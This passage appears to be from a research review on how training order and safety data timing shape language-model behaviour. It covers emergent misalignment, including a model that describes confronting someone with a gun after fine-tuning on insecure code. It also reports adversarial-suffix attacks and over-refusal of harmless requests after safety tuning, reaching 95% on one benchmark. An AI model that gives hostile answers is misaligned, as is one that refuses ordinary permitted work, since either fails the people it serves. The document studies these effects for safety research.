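The best control is the reversed schedule, in which the share of rule-breaking sentences fell from 80% to 5%, giving the same total as the rising schedule. After fine-tuning, it did as badly as a constant 80%, while the rising schedule did about as well as a constant 5%. The reversed schedule had looked better just before fine-tuning, so a developer choosing between the two then would have picked the worse model.

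One possible reason is that the first layer's attention settled earlier in training than the other layers did. After the rising schedule, the models relied more on that layer to attend from the end of the prompt back to "Bob". Early data may therefore have shaped the part of the network that later training changed least. The effect held with up to 40 rules and with more sentences. However, the main experiment used only 1,200 sentences and repeated them for 800 passes, whereas a large model is usually trained on most of its text only once. The paper calls a sentence that breaks a rule "misaligned", but this does not mean the sentence is harmful.

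### Safety data early or late in pretraining

A larger study found an advantage for starting with ordinary text and adding safety data later, though its comparison was less clean. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained text-only models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety data came from harmful web pages, which were turned into either passages that explain the danger or dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one version, the researchers also scattered a special tag through harmful text. The models got this material from the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Until then, they trained only on text rated as safe.

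With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% produced the fewest harmful responses, both before and after instruction tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, which are harmless but can still weaken refusals. The model that started at 20% did best, so the benefit of a short delay lasted through later training.

The ranking depended on how the model generated text. SafeBeam, a search method, follows ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the harmful-content tag. With this method, introducing the safety data from the start worked best at all three stages, presumably because the model had more practice predicting the tag. The timing made no noticeable difference to an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request when the model used ordinary sampling, but with SafeBeam, models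 that received the safety data later resisted the attack better.

An earlier start also meant more safety data, which were in the mixture for 600 billion tokens of training with the earliest start but only 240 billion with the 60% start. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the amount cannot be the whole explanation, because more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because there may be a best amount of safety data regardless of timing, and the paper's error ranges come from sampling each model five times, not from repeating the pretraining. A better test would be to put the same number of safety tokens into the last 40% of a run.

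Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied a different kind of data, synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. Their text-only models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 550 billion tokens. The researchers asked the models what an AI assistant would do in scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful option. Without the synthetic documents, the base model chose the harmful option 45% of the time. With 5.5 billion tokens of them spread through training, the rate fell to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, it fell from 40% to 6%.

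They then tried 500 million tokens of the same material, either in mid-training or in a short phase after it. In the base models, later placement had a larger effect, even though the late versions used about a tenth as much material. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, the advantage of late placement disappeared. The model that had seen the documents throughout chose the harmful option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the one that saw them last. With one run of each, the 2-point difference is too small to rank the two, but adding a small amount of the material late clearly gave most of the benefit.

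Documents about misbehaving AI, spread throughout training, raised the base model's rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51%, but after the same later training that model did better than one without any extra documents. When the researchers added such documents only near the end of the base model's training, the increase could persist after the later training. These versions contained less of the material, so a larger amount of it cannot explain why the increase lasted longer. Tice and colleagues also found that pretraining on good examples did not protect models from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

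### A record of what came last

Training order can also leave a trace inside a model without visibly changing its behaviour. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned the text-only Llama 3.2 1B in six stages. Each stage taught the same kind of facts about a different set of famous people, with random strings replacing their names. Only the timing therefore distinguished the groups.

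A simple classifier trained on the model's activations distinguished people the model had learned about in the first stage from those it had learned about in the last stage with about 90% accuracy, including people who were not in the classifier's training data. Accuracy was 50% when the model had studied all the facts in mixed order from the beginning, which rules out differences between the groups of people as the explanation. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the classifier's accuracy was about 85%.

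The researchers then trained the first model for another 30 passes on all six sets shuffled together. Accuracy fell to about 63%, still above chance, even though nothing in this phase rewarded the model for keeping the groups apart. The trace also depends on how much the model trains on each set, not only on when. Repeating an old set moved it to the "recent" end, and training on one set for 15 passes instead of 5 moved that set further toward the same end.

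With extra training, the model could identify the stage in which it had learned about a person with about 80% accuracy. A model could in principle use this information to treat recently taught facts or rules differently from older ones. The experiments show that the information is available, but not that models use it on their own.

### How emergent misalignment develops

In the standard example of emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code then gives hostile answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this in GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, using only text. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, to separate the effect of the code's content from the general effects of fine-tuning. One prompt began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them,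 I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described confronting the person with a gun.

The effect appeared in GPT-4o. Among the 12 open models, it appeared with both random seeds in only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, and with one seed in three others. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout the 40 steps of fine-tuning and looked for the last one that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. By that checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, with a range from 75% to 100%, so the researchers recommend stopping early. This advice is useful, but "not significantly worse" does not mean unchanged, and a larger test might detect the problem sooner. The result is also retrospective, like most forecasts of reward hacking, because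 the researchers identified the safe checkpoint after the full run.

Whether training can be stopped at a safe point depends on the content of the training data. When models were trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after 39% of the task learning, and no checkpoint kept at least 90% of that learning without misalignment. This is probably because bad medical advice resembles the behaviour that the misalignment test measures, so learning the task is nearly the same as failing the test.

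Lowering the learning rate also reduced misalignment. At 3% of the default rate, GPT-4o showed 76.5% less misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found no such benefit from changing the shape of the learning rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with cosine schedules, with and without restarts, and three schedules that repeatedly raise and lower the rate. No schedule gave clearly better general behaviour at an equal or lower training loss, and the apparent differences shrank with more test questions.

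In most of their runs, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. The two studies are compatible if a model can reach its top score on the coding task while its training loss is still falling. Using a lower learning rate or stopping earlier would then help simply because the model learns less from the bad examples.

The most direct test of order is in *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned the text-only Qwen2.5-14B on risky, then safe, then risky financial advice, and also in the opposite pattern. At first, order seemed to matter a great deal. About 40 examples of safe advice restored good behaviour, and another round of risky advice did not undo it.

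The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again, so most of the apparent protection had come from answer length rather than training order. They also found little change on a standard test of harmful requests. Emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions, so a model can keep refusing harmful requests while its other behaviour gets worse.

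### Refusals after visual tuning

Turning a language model into a vision-language model is another late training phase that can weaken the model's existing refusals. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) found that this happened even when the visual training data were safe. Adding safety examples reduced the damage but made the models reject too many harmless requests. The study suggests that vision-language training and safety training move the weights in different directions, and recommends merging weights instead of training for both at once.

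Safety fine-tuning can still cause extreme over-refusal in newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites results by Rong and others for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests. The model originally refused 21% of them, compared with 95% after fine-tuning on the safety dataset VLGuard and 64% after fine-tuning on another, Think-in-Safety. The choice of safety data affects over-refusal, but this comparison does not test the effect of when that data is used in training.

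The same paper trains models to refuse harmful requests to locate something in an image. When asked for a location, the original model refused only 4.9% of harmful requests from a domain left out of the safety training, compared with 45.7% when it could answer in words. Fine-tuning with safety data raised the refusal rate for location requests from 4.9% to 68.9%. The models wrongly refused at most 5.3% of harmless requests similar to their training data, which is an easier test than MOSSBench.

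The gap between 4.9% and 45.7% also complicates the case for separate circuits. Separation was useful in the copying experiment because the refusal was meant to apply to only one task. Here, developers want a refusal learned in one format to carry over to another, and separate circuits might prevent that. Nobody has tested how a pretraining curriculum affects this transfer in a vision-language model.

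A high refusal rate can be misleading. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studied questions that the picture cannot answer, where declining is about honesty regarding the evidence rather than safety. Further training could raise the refusal rate almost to the maximum, but some responses contained a refusal followed by an attempted answer.

Visual training can also damage text ability, though Brown and colleagues found little loss when enough text stayed in the training mixture. But ordinary text does not necessarily preserve refusals, since training on harmless text such as maths problems can weaken them.
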